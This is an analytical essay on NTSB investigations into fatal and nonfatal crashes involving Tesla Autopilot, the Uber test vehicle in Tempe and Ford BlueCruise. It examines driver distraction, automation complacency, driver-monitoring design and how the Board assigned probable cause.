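The NTSB found that the driver was not attentive and that it could not determine why, yet it attributed his inattention to "overreliance on vehicle automation" in its probable cause statement. Both can be true if overreliance explains why he felt able to look away, but not what he was looking at. However, the evidence for overreliance comes from how he used Autopilot over the whole trip, and it does not rule out another cause of his inattention in the last ten seconds, such as a sudden medical problem.

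### The operator's eyes in Tempe

In Tempe, the NTSB used video of the operator to analyse where she looked during the 39 minutes the car spent on public roads. She spent 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes when the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In roughly the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, about once every eight seconds. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

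These glances are long for ordinary driving. NHTSA's guidelines for built-in screens, which the NTSB describes in its Mountain View report, call for tasks that a driver can complete with glances of no more than two seconds each. NHTSA chose that limit because research had linked longer glances to a higher risk of crashing.

The operator last looked down six seconds before impact, just before Uber's system first detected Herzberg, and looked back up about one second before it. She was therefore looking away for almost all of the time when she could have prevented the crash.

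The video does not show what she was looking at. It shows her taking a phone from a backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and putting it in the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. Investigators later noticed a slot there that could have held a phone at a good angle for the driver, but the video does not show whether she used it.

The operator gave investigators a different account, saying that her personal phone had been in her purse and her company phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been using Uber's tablet moments before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. The log could not show whether she was looking at the tablet, but the video shows her looking below where it was mounted.

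Tempe police obtained records from the companies that ran the several video-streaming apps on the driver's personal phone. From these records, the NTSB found that her account had been streaming a television show continually from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip. It concluded that the phone had visually distracted her throughout.

That conclusion is an inference, because the streaming records show that the programme was playing but not that the operator was watching it. During her later prosecution, she maintained that she had only been listening to the show on her personal phone and had been looking at her work phone. Neither the video nor the streaming records can settle this, although her account differs from what she first told investigators. If she was right, the Board identified the wrong phone, but her eyes were still off the road for five of the last six seconds. The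 distinction would matter more to Uber's share of the responsibility, since she might have been reading messages from work.

### The phone at Mountain View

The California Highway Patrol found two of Huang's iPhones at the scene and returned them to his family, who sent them to Apple, Huang's employer. Apple identified the badly damaged one, an iPhone 8 Plus found among the debris on the highway, as a development model used mainly for business. With Apple's help, the NTSB recovered three unencrypted diagnostic logs from this phone. An iPhone creates such logs when an app crashes, so that developers can find the fault. All three logs showed that a game had been active during the drive and was in the foreground when the car crashed.

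The phone's data use supports the logs. In the last 11.5 minutes, the phone transferred an average of 204 kilobytes a minute, its highest rate in the 12 hours before the crash. It had used less than one kilobyte a minute while Huang slept. The NTSB estimates that online gaming uses about 200 kilobytes a minute and web browsing 250, so the rate alone could not identify a game. Combined with the logs, however, it is good evidence that the game was running and connected.

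There is less evidence that Huang was playing the game in the last few seconds. It appeared to need a player's hands, but the logs could not show whether he was holding the phone, and a game left open might exchange data without anyone touching it. The car detected at least one hand on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds. He could have held the phone in the other hand, or put it down between moves.

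The Board wrote that a game had "likely" distracted him because he had an unobstructed view of traffic cones, a fallen barricade and the attenuator but did not respond to them, no hands were detected on the wheel, and he had a game open. Distraction by the game explains this evidence better than anything else the investigators found, but the car had no camera, so they could not confirm it.

Older logs showed that he had also used the game on each of the previous four mornings, between 9 and 10 a.m., on his way to work. His wife told investigators that he loved games but never played while driving. On 19 March, one of those four mornings, he corrected Autopilot's turn towards the same barrier within two seconds, so using the game on a drive did not always stop him from noticing a mistake.

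Huang's steering record is also a good test of whether torque measures engagement. On the day of the crash, the car detected his hands for about two-thirds of the time he used Autopilot, compared with about 1 percent for the Williston driver. Neither man reacted, although Huang was far more engaged by Tesla's measure.

### The research on passive monitoring

The NTSB linked all three crashes to automation complacency or overreliance. It cited evidence of complacency from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

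In this research, people were less likely to detect a failure when failures were rare, so a more reliable driving system can make the driver less watchful. People were also less complacent when the task was simple. Supervising a car that drives itself may not be simple, even on a familiar road, because the person has to monitor the traffic as well as the software.

The first result fits the Tempe operator well. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, so she had good reason to expect another uneventful lap. She could also respond quickly to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, but it gave her no useful warning about Herzberg.

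Complacency explains Huang's behaviour less well, because he knew that Autopilot had turned towards that barrier before and should have been most alert there. He may have relied on his ability to catch the error again, in which case he was overconfident in himself as well as in the car.

The research also describes a tendency across many people and cannot establish whether it affected a particular person. The Board called the operator's 26.5-second look down on the previous lap "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Complacency can make such a choice seem safe, but deliberately looking away is different from mind-wandering during a dull task.

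### Would they have been distracted anyway?

People also use phones in cars without automation. A national survey cited by the NTSB estimated that 9.7 percent of American drivers were using a handheld or hands-free phone at a typical daylight moment in 2018. Another study of more than 3,000 drivers found that handling a phone made a crash more than three times as likely. In cars without automation, Huang might still have played his game and the operator might still have streamed her show.

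The logs from Huang's earlier drives do not establish whether he played the game only when Autopilot was steering. Autopilot was on all four recorded times he had the game open, but that could be chance. On the day of the crash, he used Autopilot for just over three-quarters of the drive. If he used it that much every morning and opened the game at random moments, there would be about a one in three chance that Autopilot was on all four times (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). This estimate is not the NTSB's.

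The length of the distraction is much better evidence that automation played a part. At 44 mph, a car covers about a third of a mile in 26.5 seconds. Someone steering an ordinary car who looked down for that long would almost certainly drift out of the lane, and most drivers know this and look up much sooner. Automation removes that immediate consequence. The Williston driver also could not have kept his hands off an ordinary car's wheel for minutes at a time. Even if all three drivers would have been tempted to look away without automation, they could hardly have done it in the same way.

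A stronger test would compare the same person with the automation on and off. Uber's stored video might have allowed this for the operator, if it included enough manual driving, but the NTSB analysed her glances only from the night of the crash. Without such a comparison, complacency explains well how long these people could look away, but is a weaker explanation of why they wanted to.

After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked phone manufacturers to make phones automatically disable distracting functions in a moving vehicle, except in emergencies. Apple already offered a feature that silenced calls and messages, but a survey found that only about one in five iPhone owners had set it to switch on automatically. Disabling these functions would help in any car, with or without automation, but phones would have to distinguish drivers from passengers.

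### Better ways to sense attention

In 2017 the NTSB asked the six carmakers with Level 2 systems to find better ways to sense whether a driver was engaged, and to alert drivers who were not. Most replied that they had plans or work under way. In its Mountain View report, the NTSB classified Tesla's response as unacceptable. It also asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and asked NHTSA to require monitoring that met those standards in every new passenger vehicle with Level 2 automation.

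One option was to keep measuring torque but warn drivers sooner. A European regulation described in the Williston report called for a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, and for the steering system to switch off after a minute. If the timer had started at the Williston driver's last input, he would have been warned 96 seconds before the crash and lost automatic steering 51 seconds before it, unless he touched the wheel. Judging by the rest of his trip, he probably would have touched it and carried on. At Mountain View the rule would have made no difference in the final seconds, because the car last detected Huang's hands about six seconds before impact.

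A camera can detect that a driver is looking away, which a steering-torque sensor can miss. If an alarm like the one Uber installed after the crash had sounded whenever the operator looked down for three seconds, it would have sounded seven times in roughly the last three minutes, including once about three seconds before impact. The recorded speeds imply that she would then have had about 1.8 seconds to look up, recognise the danger and brake fully, which is tight but possible.

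It is harder to say how well a production system would do this. When the Williston report came out, researchers in Virginia and Sweden were still filming drivers of partly automated cars to find out how they behaved. Toyota had put eye-tracking in some Lexus cars, and Volvo had announced plans for it. The 2018 Cadillac CT6 used an infrared camera on the steering column to track the driver's head. Head position is a weaker measure than gaze, because a driver can look down at a phone without moving their head much.

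Even accurate eye-tracking cannot detect every kind of distraction. The NTSB cites research in which hands-free devices impaired drivers by occupying their minds, and such drivers may keep their eyes on the road. A driver can also block the camera lens, which apparently defeated the stricter monitoring in NHTSA's tests of recalled Teslas. Ford's hands-free system also watched the driver with a camera, and the NTSB was able to examine how well that worked after two fatal crashes in 2024.

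## Dividing the cause among drivers, automation, road authorities and regulators

The Board found that the person in the driver's seat had been inattentive in all three core cases, but it treated that inattention differently in each probable cause. At Williston, it cited the inattention together with another driver's mistake. At Tempe, the inattention was the entire probable cause, and at Mountain View, the Board ranked it second to an Autopilot error.

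| | Williston, 2016 | Tempe, 2018 | Mountain View, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation | The operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her | Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of system limitations, and the driver's lack of response due to distraction (likely by a phone game) and overreliance on Autopilot |
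| Contributing factors | The automation's design, which let the driver disengage for long periods and use it against the manufacturer's guidance | Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk; the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing | The car's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement |
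| Contributing to the severity of injuries | None | None | The damaged attenuator, which the California Highway Patrol had not reported and Caltrans had not repaired in time |
| Only in findings or recommendations | NHTSA, the Department of Transportation, five other carmakers, two trade associations | NHTSA, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | NHTSA, the Department of Transportation, the federal workplace safety agency, SAE International, Apple and other phone makers |

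### From two drivers to the software

In its Williston statement, NTSB wrote that the automation's design had contributed to the driver's overreliance on it, which makes the design only an indirect cause of the crash. The statement did not name Tesla. For the Mountain View crash, NTSB named "the Tesla Autopilot system" at the start of the probable cause and wrote that the car's poor monitoring of the driver had contributed to the crash itself.

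Tesla still had not replied to the Williston recommendations, which clearly annoyed the Board, but the evidence alone justified the new wording. Autopilot had failed to react to a truck at Williston, whereas at Mountain View it steered the car into danger.

The Tempe statement does not fit this progression. It does not list the software's failure to recognise Elaine Herzberg as a probable cause or a contributing factor, and it mentions the automated system only as something the operator failed to monitor. NTSB included the failure in its findings, as a limitation that Uber should have managed. It reasoned that a system under development can be expected to fail, so the risk to the public depends on the safeguards around it. This reasoning is sensible for a test programme, and it explains why so much of the statement concerns Uber's management. But it oddly leaves software that Uber was building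 to do the whole driving task out of the probable cause at Tempe, when Autopilot, which needed constant supervision, is part of the probable cause at Mountain View.

The Board also treated people who crossed a car's path inconsistently. The truck driver at Williston and Herzberg both moved in front of a vehicle that had the right of way, and neither crash would have happened otherwise. Yet the Board made the truck driver's failure to yield part of the probable cause, and Herzberg's crossing only a contributing factor. It may have expected more of a professional driver with a clear view and room to wait. That would be reasonable, but it would mean the Board was judging responsibility as well as causation.

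The Board was less careful about drugs in Herzberg's case than in the truck driver's. The truck driver had used marijuana, but investigators could not determine whether it had impaired him, so the Board left it out of the cause. In its Tempe statement, the Board called Herzberg "impaired", although it found only that drug use had "possibly" affected her perception and judgement.

The Board listed California's two agencies separately because the attenuator affected how badly Huang was injured, not whether the car crashed. If the Board had been explaining his death instead of the crash, it could have named both agencies alongside Autopilot, since it thought a working attenuator would most likely have saved him.

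### How the Board settles the wording

The staff's draft report proposes a probable cause, which members must debate in public under the Government in the Sunshine Act, a federal law on open meetings. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigaton into the Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) described such a meeting as the first time members and staff had met together to discuss the draft. Members can still speak to staff individually beforehand. In the usual order, shown in an NTSB (2026) agenda for a meeting on automated driving, staff present one subject at a time and answer questions before members turn to the proposed findings, causes and recommendations. Members can propose amendments before they vote and file a separate statement afterwards.

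At its meeting on the Tempe crash, the Board adopted the staff's entire draft without amendment, according to a law firm's summary, Eckert Seamans' *NTSB Shares Investigation Findings and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality* (2019). Staff had therefore already listed Uber as a contributing factor before the meeting. The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* reports a 3–0 vote on the probable cause.

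The chairman, Robert Sumwalt, opened the meeting by calling the actions of the system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's ineffective safety culture (Transport Topics, 2019). He also called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. He could have proposed moving Uber into the probable cause to reflect this view, but he voted for the draft as it stood.

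NHTSA's share of the responsibility was also open to argument. Jennifer Homendy, then a Board member and now its chairwoman, said at the Board's meeting on the Tempe crash that there had been a "major failing on the federal government's part — and the state of Arizona", according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. Of the two governments, only Arizona appears in the probable cause statement. One likely reason is that Arizona directly controlled testing on its roads and used that power to suspend Uber after the crash. NHTSA's failure to require safety reports from developers had a weaker link to this death.

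When a board member asked at the Mountain View meeting what the draft said about NHTSA's oversight, a staff member replied that it called the agency's approach "misguided", according to live captions that a reader copied into *Model X Crash on US-101 (Mountain View, CA)*, a thread on a Tesla owners' forum. The NTSB's published report uses the same word and explains that NHTSA "essentially relies on waiting for problems to occur". The NTSB kept the staff's criticism as a finding but did not include it in the statement of cause.

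In a companion to the Mountain View report, the Board did name NHTSA as a contributor to a 2019 Tesla crash in Delray Beach, Florida, because the agency had not acted on the Williston recommendation to verify that carmakers limited where their systems could operate. That is compatible with not naming NHTSA in the Mountain View report. When Huang crashed, the recommendation was only six months old, and he was on the kind of highway for which Tesla intended Autosteer.

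### What the members added

Each of the three reports includes one separate statement by a member. All three statements are concurrences, so no member recorded a disagreement with the ranking.

Christopher Hart's Williston statement, which Sumwalt joined, put more weight on Tesla's design than the probable cause had. Hart wrote that the crash showed what can happen when a company introduces automation "because we can", without adequately considering the people who will use it. He objected to the name "Autopilot" because airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when an autopilot is on, but car owners may conclude that they need not pay attention. He was also troubled by systems that stop the car in its lane when the driver ignores repeated warnings, since other vehicles may hit it. He thought a system without a "graceful exit" from such situations perhaps should not be in use.

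Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman, spread responsibility for the Tempe crash more widely. He applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber's managers as well as to the operator, because the managers had removed the second person from the car once testing seemed to be going well. He also thought Herzberg bore some responsibility for her own safety, though he acknowledged that some would call this victim-blaming. He wrote that NHTSA should "put safety first and technology advancement second".

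Homendy's statement on the Mountain View crash is mostly about NHTSA. She argued that the agency's recall power was important but came too late, because NHTSA can use it only after a problem has appeared, often after people have died. She also accused the Department of Transportation of caring more about protecting innovation than about safety. All four other members joined the statement, so the whole Board endorsed stronger criticism of NHTSA than any in the report's findings.

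### Did the Board rank the operator too high?

The main objection to the Tempe statement is that it understates the role of a design that depended on human vigilance. The Board itself had found that prolonged distraction is typical of people who monitor automation, so a system that becomes lethal when they are distracted has a design fault.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system's failure, even when that person had limited control over the system. The person absorbs the blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact. The comparison is imperfect because the operator at Tempe could have braked at any time, but it fits the way the statement of cause left out the software's error and included hers.

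The Mountain View statement strengthens this objection. If the Board had followed the same pattern for Tempe, it would have listed the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path before the operator's failure to respond.

The Board's defenders can reply that the probable cause is only one part of a long report, and that the contributing factors and recommendations address the wider failures. Eleven of the 19 Tempe findings concern Uber's software, decisions or later reforms, while two concern the operator's inattention. None of the six recommendations is about disciplining operators. Uber also took the criticism seriously enough to promise in August 2020 that it would publish more safety information, as Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*.

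Another defence is that Uber had trained the operator and was paying her to watch the road. Tesla owners receive no such training, and Michael Graham, a Board member and former test pilot, complained at the Mountain View meeting that Tesla was in effect using them as test drivers. It is fair to expect more of a professional, and this partly explains why the Board named the operator's lapse alone as the probable cause of her crash but Huang's as only part of the probable cause of his.

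These replies work better for specialists than for the public, who mostly learn about a report from the news. SiliconANGLE's *NTSB report into fatal Uber crash lays blame with safety driver* (2019) called the operator "primarily at fault". ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, called Uber's safety culture "the major culprit". Electrek described the culture as the leading probable cause, which is wrong. Although the Board had ranked its conclusions, readers of these articles could form opposite ideas of who was mainly responsible.

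On balance, the objection is right about the wording, but it doesn't undermine the investigation. A joint probable cause would have matched the evidence better, and the Board could have adopted one without changing any of its findings or recommendations.

### Should drivers bear more of the blame?

Other critics think the Board was too hard on Tesla. They argue that Tesla sold Autopilot as assistance and told drivers to stay alert, so it should not be held responsible for people who ignored that instruction. The family of the Williston driver rejected claims that the car had killed him, saying "That is simply not the case", according to *Tesla autopilot fatal crash ntsb*, a copy of a report by The Verge. An anonymous commenter on *NTSB comes down hard on Tesla, Driver Monitoring, AEB* (2020), a blog post by the software developer Brad Templeton, wrote that the Tesla finding went "way too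 far" and that the Uber finding had been "way too soft".

Huang's case best supports this argument, and Homendy raised it herself at the meeting. She expected people to say that the Board was picking on Tesla when a distracted driver had ignored a problem he knew about and California had not repaired its broken attenuator. Staff answered that the Board had been interested in automated cars since Google's briefings in 2014, and that it had seen similar problems with automation in other forms of transport.

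That answer addressed the charge of bias but not the driver's responsibility, on which staff conceded a good deal. Thomas Chapman, another member, pointed out that the report's appendix listed about 50 warnings from Tesla's manual. A staff member said that drivers in general often misunderstand their systems, but that in the four Tesla crashes the Board had investigated, the problem was perhaps less a lack of knowledge than a failure to follow the rules. This does not fit well with the Williston report, in which the Board found that the driver's use of Autopilot indicated "a lack of understanding of system limitations".

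Sumwalt also criticised owners who "pretend" that their partly automated cars are self-driving. But in the same remarks, quoted in The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, he criticised the industry for introducing technology in ways that get people injured or killed.

The Board can fault both the driver and the design because a driver's negligence doesn't excuse a design that makes negligence easy. NHTSA had taken a similar position in its enforcement guidance, warning that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it fails to allow for foreseeable distraction. Staff also told the Mountain View meeting that the manufacturer essentially decides whether its system counts as Level 2, and so as "assistance". If that label settled who was responsible, a carmaker could make its customers responsible by choosing it.

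Huang was still part of the cause, and the Board treated him as such. The Mountain View statement is the most balanced of the three because it describes both what the software did wrong and what Huang failed to do about it.

### Prosecutors and settlements

Criminal prosecutors made a narrower decision in the Tempe case. In March 2019, eight months before the Board adopted its report, prosecutors in Yavapai County, Arizona, decided not to charge Uber. They had taken the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had a conflict of interest. The decision concerned Uber as a corporation (Associated Press, 2019), so it left open whether the operator would be charged.

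A grand jury in Maricopa County indicted the operator for negligent homicide in August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

To prove negligent homicide in Arizona, prosecutors must show that the defendant caused a death through criminal negligence. To prove endangerment, they must show that the defendant recklessly exposed someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, but not that she caused a death. Her endangerment conviction therefore does not legally establish the Board's probable cause, that her inattention led to the crash.

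The decision not to charge Uber did not clear the company of the failures the Board later described. Prosecutors would have had to prove a specific offence beyond reasonable doubt. A weak safety culture is not an offence in itself, and it would be hard to show that any particular decision, such as removing the second operator, was a crime. The Board only had to judge what had probably happened and what might prevent it from happening again. It could also name Uber as a contributing factor, while prosecutors could only decide whether to charge it.

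The Board thought Uber, its managers and the state had all helped to create the risk, but only the operator was convicted of a crime. This gives some support to those who worry about how the Board ranked the operator among the causes.

The civil settlements are even weaker evidence of each company's share of the cause, because a company may settle to avoid the cost of a trial, the risk of losing or publicity. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, before investigators had published anything about its software. Tesla settled with Huang's family in April 2024, shortly before a trial was due to begin. Neither company disclosed the terms.

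A trial in the Huang case might have allowed a closer comparison with the Board's findings, because California juries can divide fault by percentage, although the Board never gives percentages itself. The jury's percentages could still have differed from the Board's ranking, since the law bars Board reports as evidence in such cases and the jury would have been deciding who should pay damages.

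## Later investigations of Tesla and Ford crashes, 2018 to 2026

After the Williston crash, the NTSB concluded that steering wheel torque is a poor measure of attention, and that drivers may misuse a system that also works on roads it isn't meant for. One crash was weak evidence for general claims about partly automated cars. The NTSB then investigated several more crashes, with different drivers and roads and, in 2024, a different carmaker (Ford).

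### Culver City, January 2018

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following a large vehicle in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire truck responding to an earlier collision on the other side of the freeway was parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. The vehicle ahead moved right to go around it, but the Tesla stayed in the lane and hit the fire truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt.

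According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the vehicle ahead of the Tesla left the lane three to four seconds before the impact. The Tesla had been following it at 21 mph, but the driver had set the cruise speed to 80 mph, so the car accelerated towards the truck. The Tesla first detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and gave a collision warning, too late to help. Automatic emergency braking did not activate. Engineers call this a "cut-out" scenario, and it is hard for driver-assistance systems because the sensors have little time to assess the obstacle.

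A driver watching the road could probably have stopped. If he had taken 1.5 seconds to react while the car sped up, and then braked at 0.8 g, he would have needed about 80 feet, and the Tesla covered more than 110 feet in its last three seconds. (This is a rough estimate, not the NTSB's.)

Investigators never established what had distracted the driver. He told them he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and told police the radio had distracted him. A witness driving alongside thought the driver was looking down at a phone or similar device in his left hand. Phone records ruled out calls and texts but could not show whether he was using an app.

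The car's data showed that Autopilot required little of the driver. It was on for 29 minutes of the trip and detected his hands for 78 seconds, about 4 percent of that time. It detected no hands in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds but gave no warning, because at 8 to 25 mph on a divided highway the software waited ten minutes before warning the driver. Earlier in the final stretch of Autopilot driving, it had displayed four warnings, only one of which progressed to a chime.

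The driver said he kept a light touch on the wheel with his hand resting on his knee. If he did, the sensor mostly failed to detect it, which supports the Board's view of torque.

The NTSB's probable cause for the Culver City crash had three parts: the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, a design that let him disengage from driving, and his use of the system against Tesla's warnings. At Williston, the NTSB had listed the design only as a contributing factor. It did not explain the change, but no other driver had made a mistake at Culver City, which left only the Tesla and its driver as possible causes.

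Tesla replied, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2019), that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance" and that the system locks out drivers who ignore its warnings. The system does lock out such drivers, but that is a weak defense in this case because the driver responded to his warnings and still didn't see the fire truck.

### Delray Beach, March 2019

The crash at Delray Beach, Florida, closely resembled the one at Williston. At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a truck leaving a farm's driveway slowed at the stop sign but did not stop, and began to cross US Highway 441. A Tesla Model 3 was approaching on Autopilot at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the driver.

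Investigators had much better data this time. Tesla supplied the car's event data recorder report, its log, about six seconds of video from the forward camera and still images from all eight cameras. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* also draws on the farm's security video. The truck driver said that a car in the right lane had flashed its lights, which he took as an offer to let him cross. The log showed that the Tesla's headlights had been on low beam for at least 45 seconds, so the signal had not come from the Tesla.

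This time investigators had evidence beyond missing log entries of what the car had detected. Tesla told them that the camera system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and that camera and radar data had never matched on an object, a condition for emergency braking. The company added that it had not designed the system to brake for crossing traffic, although a driver had died in the same way nearly three years earlier.

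The driver had switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7. Tesla had shortened its warning times considerably since Williston, but at 69 mph the first warning would have come only after about 25 seconds without hands detected. Even the European limit of 15 seconds would not have produced a warning in time. A driver can take his hands off the wheel and fail to notice a truck well before any practical steering-torque timer runs out, so shorter timers could not have fixed the problem the Board had identified.

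The NTSB's evidence on the driver is weaker. It took the lack of torque as a sign of disengagement, "likely due to overreliance", although it had already called torque a poor measure. His wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot, and he had not been on the phone or texting. His failure to react to a truck in plain view is better evidence, but he had much less time than the Williston driver. The security video shows another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck began to cross only afterward. At 69 mph, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and braked at 0.8 g would have needed about as much road to stop as the car covered in 3.5 seconds. The NTSB's claim that an attentive driver could have taken "evasive action" is reasonable, since such a driver could also have swerved or slowed, but the margin was small.

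The NTSB cited the repetition mainly to criticize Tesla and NHTSA. In 2017 it had asked six carmakers to limit their systems to suitable conditions, and only Tesla had never formally responded. Tesla's software still let drivers use Autopilot on the stretch of US 441 around the crash, which had 34 intersecting roads and driveways in five miles. Tesla had told investigators in the Mountain View case that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

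NHTSA told the NTSB that it had "no current plans" to develop a way to check that carmakers imposed these limits, but that it would act if it found a defect trend. IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* described the report as more sparring between the two agencies.

The probable cause followed the Williston wording almost exactly, combining the truck driver's failure to yield with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. The board went further in its contributing factors, citing Tesla for a design that let the driver disengage from driving and for failing to restrict where Autopilot worked, and NHTSA for not developing a way to verify such restrictions.

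The case against Tesla is strong. The Board had claimed only that the risk would remain until the software restricted its own use, and the Delray Beach crash supports that claim, even though a second crash is little evidence of how often such crashes happen. Tesla had not added the restriction, so the driver could switch on Autopilot there. The 2023 crash at Warrenton, Virginia, was a third of the same kind. The case against NHTSA is less direct, because a method of checking safeguards would have saved the Delray Beach driver only if NHTSA had finished it within about 18 months and then persuaded or forced Tesla to change the software.

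### Ford BlueCruise in San Antonio

Ford was not among the six carmakers that received the 2017 recommendations, but its BlueCruise system had versions of both safeguards the Board wanted. Its hands-free mode worked only on "Blue Zones", limited-access highways that a supplier had mapped in detail, though its hands-on mode could be used on any type of road. A camera on the steering column watched the driver's eyes and head. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles in separate crashes eight days apart, killing three people.

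The first crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane, and the Ford ran into the back of it at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

The final report, NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), explains how the camera failed to keep the driver's attention on the road. The system treated a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds looking away from the road. It then gave increasingly urgent alerts and eventually slowed the car. But any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer, so a driver could watch the road only about 4 percent of the time and never receive an alert.

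In the last five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver alternated between looking at the road and at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. Each look at the screen lasted between 1 and 1.6 seconds, while his three looks at the road totaled at most 0.4 seconds. The system recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and each time he only had to look up briefly to clear the alert.

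Each look at the screen was also shorter than the two seconds that NHTSA's guidelines allow for a built-in display. The danger came from the total time spent looking at the screen, which neither the guidelines' limit on single glances nor Ford's timer measured. The camera was still far more useful to investigators than a torque sensor. At Mountain View they had to infer distraction from a phone's crash logs, but here they could follow the driver's gaze in steps of a fifth of a second.

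### Why the Ford did not brake

Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Ford wanted to avoid false braking, because at long range the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. But hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph, automatic emergency braking was the only system that could stop the car for a stationary vehicle.

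Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect emergency braking of that generation to respond either, given the speed, the darkness and the stationary target. Ford's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off or specifically warn that emergency braking might miss stationary vehicles, so owners could not learn from it that a car steering itself at 75 mph was unlikely to stop for a parked car. Tesla's manual had warned drivers about stationary obstacles.

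It is unclear whether the Ford's sensors detected the Honda. The module that should have recorded this and images from the forward camera held no data about the crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power before it could save the data.

The Honda probably had at least one light on. Its hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, and an NTSB laboratory found a stretched filament in one rear bulb, which happens when a lit, hot bulb receives a violent jolt. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford didn't remember seeing any lights on the Honda, but she changed lanes in time without jerking the wheel. She was not using cruise control, and her lane change is good evidence that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

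### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise in a Ford on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The car was going 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra both died. One had been standing beside the cars and the other had been getting out. As in San Antonio, a car ahead of the Ford had just swerved clear of the stopped cars, but in Philadelphia that car then crashed into the roadside barriers.

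Alcohol had impaired the Ford driver, and cannabis may have impaired her further. Ford had designed its camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. The system also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at an object held in the same line of sight. NTSB investigators tested this with a volunteer holding a phone upright in that position. They concluded that the driver could have used a phone this way without an alert, and thought she probably had.

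BlueCruise could operate at 72 mph, 27 mph over the speed limit. Ford offered a form of cruise control that adjusted to speed limits, but drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit, or use BlueCruise without it. The car did not record whether this feature was on or what limit it had detected. Because the car was traveling more than 20 mph over the limit, the feature was presumably off or using a different limit.

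Prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence. The case was still pending when the Board met in March 2026, according to Newsday.

### What the Board concluded about BlueCruise

On 31 March 2026, the Board attributed the San Antonio crash to the Ford driver's distraction, likely by the navigation display, and found that the distraction resulted from overreliance on the automation. The Ford system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position in the lane. The Honda may have been there because its driver had been drinking. His blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit.

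The Board listed the driver's impairment first among the causes of the Philadelphia crash, followed by distraction and her overreliance on and misuse of the automation. It found that her speed and Ford's "inadequate integration" of speed control with BlueCruise contributed to the crash.

The San Antonio statement is too easy on Ford. It describes the failure to brake as an inability, although Ford had deliberately stopped the cruise control from responding above 65 mph. It also omits the camera's timer, which the Board found let drivers stay distracted. At Mountain View, the Board had listed Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor, and the evidence against Ford's monitoring was more precise. In defence of the wording, nobody knows whether another alert would have kept this driver's eyes on the road, since the alert eight seconds before the crash did not.

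The NTSB issued six new recommendations:

- NHTSA should require partly automated cars to notify their makers of serious crashes, to record data on the automation, and to have driver monitoring that minimises disengagement and misuse.
- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for these systems, including maximum speeds based on what the systems can handle.
- Ford should make its monitoring add up short distractions and distinguish the road from a phone, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set tighter speed tolerances.

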